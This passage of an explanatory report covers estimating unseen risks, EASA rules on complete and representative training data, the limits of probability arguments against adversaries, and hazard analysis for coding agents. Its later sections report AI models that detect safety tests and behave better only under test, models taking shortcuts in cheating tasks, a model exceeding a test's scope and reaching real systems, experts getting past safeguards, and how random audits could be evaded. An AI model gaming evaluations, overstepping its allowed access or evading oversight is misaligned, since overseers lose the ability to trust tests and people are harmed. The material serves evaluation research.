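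Böhme and colleagues proposed corrections, such as making a separate estimate for each of the fuzzer's starting inputs and averaging the results. Other researchers have suggested waiting until the number of paths seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, because the bias should mostly be gone by then. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this on artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code, so the question was still open in February 2026.

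Road testers also change what they sample. A team that finds a problem at roadworks will probably send cars to more roadworks, and its count of singletons then comes from a mix of routes that no customer drives. This is a good way to find hazards, but the team should estimate the unseen mass from separate, ordinary driving. Böhme's figures likewise apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and an attacker can choose others.

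### Small probability and large harm

An estimate of the unseen mass is a probability, so it does not measure how much harm each event does. Koopman imagines someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what they pay. The sample will almost certainly not include the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million but is the reason people buy tickets. He compares severe crashes to a grand prize that is a loss instead of a win, too rare to appear in the data but the outcome that matters most.

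Pal and colleagues define a version of blind-spot mass that weights each state by its harm, and in their illustration a fall counts five times as much as walking. But nobody can assign a weight to an event they haven't thought of.

In theory, Good–Turing can get round this if engineers add up the harm from the singletons, instead of counting them, and divide by n. On average, this gives almost exactly the expected harm from unseen kinds of event. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 incidents, including ten singletons that each cost £1,000 in repairs. The estimate is then £1 of unseen harm per incident. Suppose another kind of incident occurs once in a million and costs £10 million. It adds £10 per incident to the true figure, but there is a 99% chance that it is missing from the record, which leaves the estimate at about £1. If it occurs once, the estimate jumps to about £1,001. The average over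 many fleets is right, but nearly every fleet gets an estimate that is much too low.

An estimate of the unseen mass is more useful if engineers can limit how bad any single event could be. The expected harm from unseen events then can't exceed the unseen mass multiplied by the worst possible loss. A 4% chance of meeting something new may be acceptable for a light delivery robot that moves at walking pace, because it can't do much damage whatever it meets. A car on a freeway has no such limit, so its makers would need either a far smaller unseen mass or protection that works even when they haven't foreseen the cause, like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery.

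## Complete and representative training data

A fleet's driving records can show which situations a finished car has and hasn't encountered. When developers train a neural network on similar records, the data also determine how it behaves, so the system may fail in situations missing from the data. Regulators have therefore begun to require evidence that training data are complete and representative. A dataset can easily have one of these properties without the other.

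### When data replace part of the specification

Engineers write conventional aircraft software from requirements and trace each piece of code back to one of them. This doesn't work for software that finds the runway in camera images, because nobody can write rules for what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. Developers instead collect images, mark the runway in each, and train a network to reproduce the marks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

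The developers still have a requirement, such as locating the runway to within a metre, but the images and marks supply the detail that a specification would otherwise contain. If the people marking the images trace the edge of the tarmac instead of the painted line, the network will learn to find the wrong edge, and a reviewer who reads only the code won't see the mistake.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its response learning assurance. It means planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data it hasn't seen. Developers first define the ODD and write requirements for the data. They then collect and label the data and divide them into three sets for training, tuning the settings and the final test. After training, they test the model, convert it to run on the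 aircraft's computer, and test it again.

EASA's version of the ODD is unusually detailed. It includes each parameter's distribution as well as its range, and can include sensor properties, such as blur from a vibrating camera.

### A hundred images in a million

EASA considers a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, where the developer's own data requirements define "sufficiently". Despite its name, completeness is only a list claim, because it concerns only the stated ODD. A dataset is representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to what the system will meet in use.

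Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a snow-covered runway. A representative set of a million images has about 100 such images, which may be too few for the network to learn from. If the developers add 9,900 more, they make up about 1% of the data and the set is no longer representative.

The same conflict affects testing. Suppose the network misses the runway in 20% of snowy images and 0.1% of others:

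| Test set | Snowy images | Expected errors on snow | Expected errors in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 100 | 20 | 1,020 | 0.10% |
| With extra snow | 10,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.30% |

The representative set gives the right error rate for ordinary use, but its 20 snow errors are easy to overlook among 1,000 others. The extra snow makes the weakness obvious and triples the apparent error rate. Developers can get both answers by measuring the error separately for each condition and weighting the results by how often each occurs:

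0.0001 × 20% + 0.9999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.10%

Developers need an outside source for snow's real-world frequency of 0.0001, because a dataset with extra snow no longer reflects it. EASA wants developers to pay attention to both completeness and representativeness in all three datasets. It also lets them fill gaps with rotated, cropped or synthetic images. Adding these images can change the frequencies, so developers who do this should record the original proportions.

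### What the rules require

EASA's definitions come from Issue 02 of a concept paper published in March 2024, which is guidance for developers and not yet law. The paper applies to systems that assist people or work under their oversight, and excludes any that keep learning in service. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with no human present and reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on 12 August.

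Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA was still working on this in September 2026. Developers also have to choose their own methods for now. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools would meet EASA's objectives.

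An industry standard may fill some of that gap. SAE International, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. When EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, the two bodies expected to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

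ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in 2024. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that it requires a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the matching dataset requirement. For the runway network, a reviewer could start from "finds snow-covered runways" and look up how many snowy images the developers had asked for, or start from the images and find out why they were included. The specification lists completeness and representativeness as separate properties, but leaves how to divide the operating conditions into categories to other standards or expert judgement.

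Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will require the data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Providers will also have to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and decide how to address them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

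The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through aviation law. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

### Filling the cells

EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the ODD into cells, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the data points in each. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ cells, or about 9.8 million, so a million images can cover at most about a tenth of them.

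In practice they reach far fewer, because most flights are alike. If one range of each parameter accounts for 80% of operation, independently of the other parameters, a single cell receives 0.8¹⁰ of the images, or about 107,000 of the million. Developers who wanted 100 images in every cell would need almost a billion, and would have to stage or simulate most of them. They could remove impossible cells, such as snow in a heatwave, but this would rarely shrink the problem enough.

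Alternatively, developers could count pairs of parameters, as testers do with scenario catalogues. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of ranges, so the dataset would have to include only 1,125 combinations. It could still lack a combination of three conditions, such as a short, snowy runway at dusk. This may be acceptable, because networks often cope with new combinations of familiar things, but counting images doesn't show whether a particular network will.

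EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project on these methods funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. The project suggested, among other methods, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots each data point along two or three of them. An empty region on the plot may indicate a missing condition. But 100 snowy images in a million contribute little to the overall variation, so the plot may leave out the direction that would separate them from the rest.

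According to EASA's summary of the MLEAP results, developers have to assess completeness case by case with several methods, and they usually also need extensive expert work and judgement.

### Matching the frequencies

For a single parameter, representativeness is easier to check. Suppose 65% of landings are by day and a sample of 1,000 images has 700 by day, where 650 would be expected. The chi-square test, one of those EASA mentions, adds up the squared differences divided by the expected counts:

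50²/650 + 50²/350 ≈ 11

Chance alone would push this score above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the sample doesn't match. But a sample of a million images, 65.2% of them taken by day, scores 17.6 and fails more clearly, even though the mismatch is trivial. If a developer reports only "passed" or "failed", the result partly reflects the size of the dataset.

Testing the parameters one at a time can also miss a serious mismatch. If 10% of the images should show snow and 35% should be taken at night, a dataset with those proportions passes both tests even if every snowy image was taken in the daytime.

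A few parameters can't describe everything in an image. EASA observes that nobody can codify every possible background. Developers can instead convert each image into a list of numbers, usually taken from inside a trained network, and measure the distances between images in this "feature space". If a test image is far from every training image, it may show something new. But images of two runways can be close together in feature space because the network's features don't capture a difference between them, even one that matters for landing.

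EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can perform in use than it did in development. In a simple version, developers test a finished model on n images that they didn't use to build it. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images the added margin is 1.2 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.12. The bound holds for a network of any complexity, but only if the test images are drawn independently from the conditions of use. It also covers only the average error rate across those conditions. A network that failed on every snowy image would add only 0.01 percentage points to the true error rate, a twelfth of the margin for a million images.

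### When the operating frequencies are uncertain

Most of these comparisons assume that developers know how often each condition occurs in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, drop that assumption. In their method, an analyst states a prior belief y about the frequency of a category, and a strength n₀, which is the number of observations the belief is worth. If k out of n real observations then fall in the category, the new estimate is

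(n₀·y + k) / (n₀ + n)

The analyst uses a range for n₀ and gets a range of estimates. Suppose the analyst expects 5% of trips to be on rainy city nights, but none of the 20 observed trips are. If n₀ is between 5 and 20, the estimate is between 1% and 2.5%. If there are still none after 2,000 trips, the estimate is at most 0.05%. A wide range shows that the answer depends mainly on the prior belief.

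The method then compares these estimates with the proportions in the test suite using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across all categories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.05 means no group of conditions differs in total probability by more than five percentage points between the two.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate this on 1,600 invented scenarios in 32 categories, defined by five two-way factors such as day or night. They deliberately included too many difficult scenarios, for instance by giving adverse weather 1.4 times its usual weight. Even so, the distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they call the suite highly representative.

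That is hard to reconcile with the oversampling. The weights they list should put the suite about 0.11 from the frequencies they assumed, which is more than 20 times the largest distance they report. The reported distance also doubles each time n₀ doubles, as it would if only the prior belief separated the two distributions. This would happen if they had used the suite's own counts in place of observations from the road. The example therefore shows how the calculation works but doesn't test whether the method can detect an unrepresentative suite. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of data often come from the same limited source in practice, and leave that problem for future work.

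### Whether the listed parameters are the right ones

Cell counts and distribution tests are useful only if the listed parameters are the ones that affect the model. Suppose all the training images came from one type of camera, and "camera type" isn't a parameter. The developers can fill every cell and match every frequency, but if the airline later fits a camera with a slightly sharper lens, the network may fail in conditions that the records show as well covered. The autopilots that failed when researchers rotated the map had the same problem with compass direction.

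EASA calls a data point that exposes such a gap a novelty. It lies inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if the developers had described the ODD correctly with at least one more parameter. To prevent such gaps, EASA wants experts on the aircraft system and on the AI to review whether the list of parameters is correct and complete. The review should identify the camera as a parameter, since EASA warns about using different cameras in development and operation. It is less likely to identify a parameter that no expert would expect a network to use.

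Developers can also use their test results to look for parameters missing from the ODD. Suppose one cell contains 1,000 test images, 100 from each of ten airports, and the network misses the runway in 20 of them. Two errors per airport would be unremarkable. If 15 of the errors come from one airport, something about that airport matters and the ODD doesn't include it. This check needs no new images, but it works only for factors that vary within the data and that somebody recorded. For example, it can't show whether the camera matters if every image came from the same one.

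### Monitoring and collecting more data

Developers don't have to get the dataset right the first time. EASA expects them to monitor whether the system is inside its ODD, detect inputs unlike the training data, and record what happens in service so they can notice when conditions change. They can restrict the ODD to conditions where the model performs well. If they find something new, they can add the missing parameter and collect more data.

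This is a strong reply, especially for a system that advises a pilot who can still see the runway. Its limits are clearest in the monitor, such as the one Abbaspour and colleagues describe for a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. At least five times a second, the monitor combines GPS, camera and radar data into a confidence score for being inside the ODD. If the score drops below 0.80, the car has to request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down. But the hazard in their analysis is a car on a motorway-like road beside a real motorway. If the monitor places the car on the motorway, the score may be high even though the car is outside the ODD, and the car then prompts the driver to take their hands off the wheel.

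A monitor that checks listed parameters can't detect a novelty, because a novelty has acceptable values for all of them. A detector that compares the raw input with the training data might detect it. But to test such a detector, developers need examples of data unlike the training data, and they can only use examples they have thought of or already encountered.

Adding a parameter also takes a lot of work. An eleventh parameter with five ranges raises the number of cells from 9.8 million to 48.8 million. The developers must label the old images, which may be impossible if nobody recorded the camera type at the time. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they also need a new approval for the modified system before it goes back into operation.

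### Models trained on general text

A company that trains a language model on much of the public web has no ODD to start from. People use the model to summarise contracts, write software or ask about a rash, and they find new uses after training ends. EASA doesn't have settled guidance for such models either, and its paper for a September 2026 conference listed large language models among the emerging technologies still up for discussion (EASA, 2026).

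To claim that the training text was complete, the company would need a list of parameters. It could use language, topic and length, but there is little reason to think these determine when the model gives dangerous advice. If the ODD is "any text", it doesn't define any cells for the company to count.

Representativeness has a clearer meaning than completeness, because the company can compare its data with what users type. Web pages are a poor match, since few are requests to an AI system, but later training on conversations brings the data closer. With usage logs, the company could calculate the total variation distance between its training data and last month's requests. That figure would go out of date when users found a new task for the model or a developer connected it to a new tool.

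The terms "complete" and "representative" become usable once somebody specifies a purpose, as Article 10 requires. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a general model can list the jobs, languages and document formats the tool will handle, and test it on a representative sample of applications. This supports a claim about the test data for that use. The web text used to train the general model is still neither complete nor representative in EASA's sense, and the firm usually can't inspect it. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The firm can learn from this summary what kinds of text were included, but not whether there was enough of any kind for recruitment.

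## Why probability arguments fail against an optimising adversary

A firm can test a recruitment tool on a representative sample of applications and learn how often it goes wrong. But suppose one odd phrase makes the tool put any applicant at the top of the list. Ordinary applicants never write it, so the sample doesn't contain it and the measured error rate doesn't reflect the flaw. If somebody finds the phrase and posts it online, it may be in half of next month's applications.

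An optimising adversary is an agent that searches for the inputs or moments at which a system fails. Whoever searched for the phrase was one, but the firm's sample was representative only of applicants who weren't searching for it.

### Averages and worst cases

The argument against relying on probabilities here has four premises:

- A coverage probability is an average over an operational profile, so it weights each situation by how often it occurs in ordinary use.
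- An adversary chooses inputs because they cause failure, however rare they are in ordinary use.
- What an adversary can do therefore depends on the worst reachable case, meaning the worst input that they can find and submit.
- An average does not limit the worst case, because a terrible outcome with a tiny weight barely changes the average.

If all four are true, a developer can't use a coverage probability to limit the harm from an adversary, however high that probability is.

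If a house has 100 windows and one is unlocked, someone who tries a window at random will find it locked 99% of the time. But a burglar will keep trying windows until one opens, so the 99% figure, though correct, is no use to the owner.

The same thing happens with much smaller numbers. Suppose a program fails on a set of inputs that make up one billionth of ordinary use. The chance that a million random tests all miss them is

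(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%

By the 3/n rule, the testers can then claim with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most three inputs in a million. The actual failure rate is 3,000 times lower than that limit. If customers submit a billion inputs a year, the program fails about once a year, which may well be acceptable. But someone who finds a failing input can submit it a million times in an afternoon, and if the program always responds the same way, it will fail every time.

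More random testing would hardly help, because testers would need about 690 million tests for a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure. A Good–Turing estimate has the same limitation, because it also concerns what turns up by chance.

The fourth premise has an exception. If a keypad accepts only 10,000 codes, testers can try all of them and find the worst case. They can rarely do this for systems that take text, images or long sequences of commands, because there are too many possible inputs. The third premise is more open to dispute, because a failure that nobody can find or cause on purpose may not matter much.

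### Measuring effort instead of time

Bev Littlewood, who defended failure probabilities for software, also asked whether security could be measured in a similar way. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), he, Brocklehurst and colleagues objected that security ratings of the time recorded how many safeguards developers had built in, not how well the system resisted attack. They wanted measures closer to those for reliability, such as the rate of breaches or the probability of completing a mission without one.

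Time is a poor scale for measuring security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues suggested using the attacker's effort instead. They called the proposal tentative and left several questions open.

Effort seems a better choice than time because it accounts for the attacker's search. American laboratories rate safes in much this way. A TL-30 label means a safe's door held out for 30 minutes of working time against experts with specified tools. A buyer can compare that with how long a burglar is likely to have before the police arrive.

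The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, similarly measures how long its experts take to get round the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round those safeguards rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

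That is real progress, but "several hours" describes one team's effort. A more skilled attacker might need less time, and the developers may never see the work of someone who practises on a private copy of a model. Estimating breaches per year from this figure would also require knowing how many people will spend that long trying.

Past frequencies are a weak basis for a security argument because attackers, unlike the weather, respond to defences. A car maker can keep using last year's rainfall data after improving its windscreen wipers. But if 90% of burglars come through the front door and everybody fits a better lock there, the 90% soon stops being true. Security engineers therefore usually start from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then argue that nobody within those limits can succeed.

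A threat model can include probabilities if it states where they come from. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate, the share of attacks on an AI system that testers judge successful, as an estimate of a quantity that exists only relative to a threat model. The threat model has to define success, give a distribution of the attackers' goals, and specify their resources. A rate of 2% therefore applies to the assumed attackers, just as the kettle's failure rate applies to particular cooks.

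The measured success rate also depends on how results are combined. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. A team that counts single attempts reports 2%. A team that makes 100 attempts at each goal, and counts the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds, reports 87% for the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons between systems are unsound because they mix measures like these.

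### When the system recognises the test

The adversary so far has been a person outside the system, but the system itself can also behave differently when it detects signs of testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An engineer could have repeated the laboratory test a thousand times and got a good result each time.

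An outside attacker makes ordinary tests unrepresentative by choosing inputs that differ from the tested ones. A system that recognises tests could undermine even a perfectly representative test set, because its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test as well as on the inputs the testers meant to vary.

An assessor can judge how strongly a clean result supports safety by comparing how likely a safe system and an unsafe one are to produce it. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% belief that a system is unsafe, and expects an unsafe system to fail 1% of tests and a safe one to fail none. An unsafe system would pass 300 tests in a row only 4.9% of the time, so 300 clean tests should lower the assessor's belief that the system is unsafe to about 1.2%.

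Now suppose the unsafe system would recognise every test and behave well. Then both safe and unsafe systems would be certain to pass all 300 tests, so a clean result is no evidence either way. The assessor's estimate should stay at 20%, even after three million tests.

Running a different set of tests may not help either. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that policy. Combining ten sources of evidence then can't provide more information about the model's safety than that policy does.

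Testing can still provide some evidence when an unsafe system recognises only some of the tests. The hypothetical figures below assume that the system behaves well in every test it recognises and as it normally would in the rest, and that the unrecognised tests are a random selection.

| Share of tests that go unrecognised | Informative tests in a set of 300 | Tests needed to match 300 informative ones |
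|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | 150 | 600 |
| 4% | 12 | 7,500 |
| 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the 4% row, the chance of a failure per test is 0.04 × 1%, or 0.04%, and 7,500 tests bring the chance of a clean result down to about 5%. This calculation depends on the unrecognised tests being a random selection. If the system fails to recognise only tests in which even an unsafe system would do nothing harmful, all 7,500 could provide no evidence of safety.

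### How often models suspect a test

The most recent official evidence is AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

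The 96% figure doesn't justify subtracting it from 100% and using 4% in the table above. It comes from one test of one model. A model can also consider whether it is in a test and decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave no differently.

Suspicion in real use matters as well. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at some fixed rate when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests, the tests could be accurate or badly misleading:

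| How often it suspects a test in real use | Misbehaviour in real use compared with tests |
|---|---|
| 96% | The same |
| 90% | 2.5 times as much |
| 1% | About 25 times as much |

So a very suspicious model may be easier to test than one that is suspicious only at the right moments. Models do seem to voice suspicion in real use. A commenter in the online discussion *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating* describes this happening when tools return errors or a file changes unexpectedly, and thinks this is why real use can prompt more suspicion than some simulations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four models could distinguish tests from real use and how likely they were to do so. Developers need to know both, since a model that can tell the difference may rarely think about it.

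Suspicion of being tested also appears in other companies' models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found it in several Chinese models. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure. That score isn't comparable with AISI's percentages, because the researchers measured different things.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

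The evidence on this is more mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have overestimated the danger.

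Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI then changed what the models were told. Telling them that a task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing had a large effect, improving results when the stated purpose was correct and worsening them when it was wrong. This suggests that a model that suspects a test but misunderstands its purpose may do worse than one that suspects nothing.

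peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large change in the more worrying direction. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, taking the rate from 57% to 53%.

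peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The added line also gives away more than the existence of a test, since a model can infer that someone is watching how it behaves as well as whether it finishes the task. That makes the result easier to reconcile with Hsu and Arnesen's. If Fable 5.2 really does respond in this way, a test that reveals its purpose would understate the shortcut rate by a factor of about five.

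Older results are also worrying. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In March 2026, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research said that such awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

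Anthropic publishes its own measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts in the company's behavioural audit scored high enough to count, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. This measure is closer to what an assessor needs than AISI's 96%, because it concerns choices and not just thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. A developer needs that estimate to correct the test results. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the limitation "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

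Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test run by AISI and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict better behaviour on the test, so repeating it won't settle the question. Varying the models' awareness, as in the experiments that Hobbhahn describes, might settle it.

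A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A model that takes more risks when it thinks nothing is real can behave worse in tests than in real use, and can cause harm during a test if that belief is wrong.

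Developers can try to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes building tests from past conversations with users, after removing identifying details. This makes the inputs more representative and gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. It is probably the best response to the sampling problem. However, past conversations can't include the new requests people will make after release, and they contain few examples of rare, serious harm.

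### Randomised defences

A defender can sometimes restore a meaningful probability by choosing at random. If a bus company checks tickets on a randomly chosen 5% of journeys, a fare dodger has a 5% chance of meeting an inspector on any journey, whatever route they choose. The company doesn't need to know the dodger's habits, because the probability comes from its own random selection.

For an AI system, the equivalent is to audit a random sample of real tasks afterwards. Suppose auditors examine 5% of tasks and detect any misbehaviour in them. A system that misbehaves in 60 tasks has a 4.6% chance of escaping notice. Recognising artificial tests doesn't help it, because the auditors are examining real work. But a system that misbehaves only once has a 95% chance of escaping, so random audits are weak protection against a single catastrophic act.

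The probability is valid only if the adversary can't predict or detect the draw. For example, a fare dodger who sees inspectors waiting at the stop will avoid them by taking the next bus.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a randomised filter blocks each attack independently with 99% probability. If the defenders permanently stop an attacker after one blocked attempt, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who can keep trying without penalty has about a 95% chance of getting through within 300 attempts. A developer who quotes the 99% figure should therefore also state how many attempts they assume an attacker can make.

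### What cryptography can promise

Cryptography shows that a searching adversary doesn't always find the weak point. The unsafe region here is a single key, which the attacker knows exists. A modern encryption key might be one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all.

This works because the key is random and secret, and because decades of public effort have found no shortcut that makes the search practical. Cryptographers state the second condition as an assumption about what an attacker with limited computing power can do. A small probability alone would not be enough, because failures like those of the program that failed on a billionth of ordinary inputs might follow a pattern that makes them easy to find.

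Even good cryptography protects only what its assumptions cover. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, cites Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud. Banks were among the largest users of cryptography, but attackers rarely needed to break it, because almost all the fraud came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures. Gaikwad adds that researchers from outside the original field later discovered whole classes of attack that its threat models had excluded.

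Developers of AI models have no comparable assumption to rely on. Nobody has shown that inputs that make a large neural network misbehave are hard to find, and AISI's experts found ways round every system they tested. Cryptography can still protect parts of an AI system, for example by verifying that a command came from an authorised person, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the command safely.

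### What adaptive testing can establish

Testers can search for failures just as adversaries do. In adaptive testing, they use each result to decide what to try next, instead of drawing inputs from an operational profile. The worst case is at least as bad as any failure they find, because an attacker could find the same one. If AISI's experts take several hours to get round a safeguard, attackers with the same skills and access could do it in that time too.

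A search that finds no failures can be good evidence of safety, even though it doesn't set an upper bound. Kaur imagines a testing campaign with a 90% chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model and a 10% chance of finding one in a safe model. If the campaign finds no failure, that result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Testers would need roughly 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence from fixed prompts that an unsafe model fails one time in 1,000 and a safe one fails half as often.

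A failed campaign is evidence that a model is safe only if the campaign succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure gives no evidence. Testers rarely know either rate. They could estimate the rates by planting known flaws in some models and checking how often the campaign finds them, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

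Gaikwad argues that automated testers can search a fixed list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but don't notice when the list is missing an entry. Benchmarks written in English by teams in a few countries tend to reflect what those teams worry about. Attackers aren't limited to the list, so a strong result from adaptive testing is evidence only about the harms and methods the testers considered. Somebody has to argue separately that an attacker wouldn't think of others.

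### Weak attackers

Many adversaries don't optimise very well. A teenager who tries a few car doors on the way home is closer to a random tester than to a professional thief. Against such adversaries, the average may be a reasonable guide.

This can be made more precise. Suppose an attacker makes every input at most K times as likely as it is in ordinary use. The chance that one of the attacker's inputs causes a failure is then at most K times the ordinary failure probability. After n clean random tests, the 3/n rule gives

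failure probability per attack ≤ 3K / n

with 95% confidence. With a million tests and K = 10, the limit is 3 in 100,000, which may be quite reassuring. For someone who has found the program's one-in-a-billion failure and submits nothing else, K is at least a billion, and the formula gives no limit at all.

Justifying a value for K is the hard part. A developer might study how people misuse a product and find that most of them ask obvious questions and soon give up. That would support a claim about typical misusers, but not about the most determined person among ten million customers. Even an unskilled attacker can find a rare failure by trying enough inputs. Someone whose computer submits 1,000 random inputs a second will send a billion in about 12 days, with a 63% chance of hitting the one-in-a-billion failure.

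Weak attackers can also copy strong ones. An expert might need months to find a failure that an amateur can reproduce in minutes from a published description. A developer who relies on a low K therefore needs to watch for such descriptions and quickly correct the flaws they reveal. This is possible for software the developer runs on its own computers, but much harder once people have downloaded copies.

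## Whether STPA works for AI agents that can change their own controls

A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can correct flaws quickly, but the model may be working on the same computers. Coding agents are AI models that carry out long programming tasks by writing files and running commands. They may have access to the software that restricts them and the tests used to evaluate their work.

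STPA looks like a natural way to find hazards in such an arrangement, because its analysts already ask how each controller decides what to do. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to frontier AI, where the controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. But the method needs five things, all of which Kletz's batch reactor could supply:

- Controllers that analysts can identify, such as the operators and the computer.
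- A list of commands, such as opening and closing two valves.
- Known feedback paths, such as the wires from the sensors.
- A process model that somebody can describe, such as the values stored in the program.
- A structure that stays the same during the analysis and afterwards.

The reactor's computer could move a valve at the wrong moment, but it couldn't fit a new valve, start a second computer or rewrite the alarm. A coding agent may be able to do the equivalent of all three.

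### A laboratory's coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried three methods on an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They looked for ways people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They didn't estimate probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened from which to calculate a rate.

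Their STPA diagram has three controllers, which act directly or indirectly on the company's codebase:

| Controller | Commands |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's |
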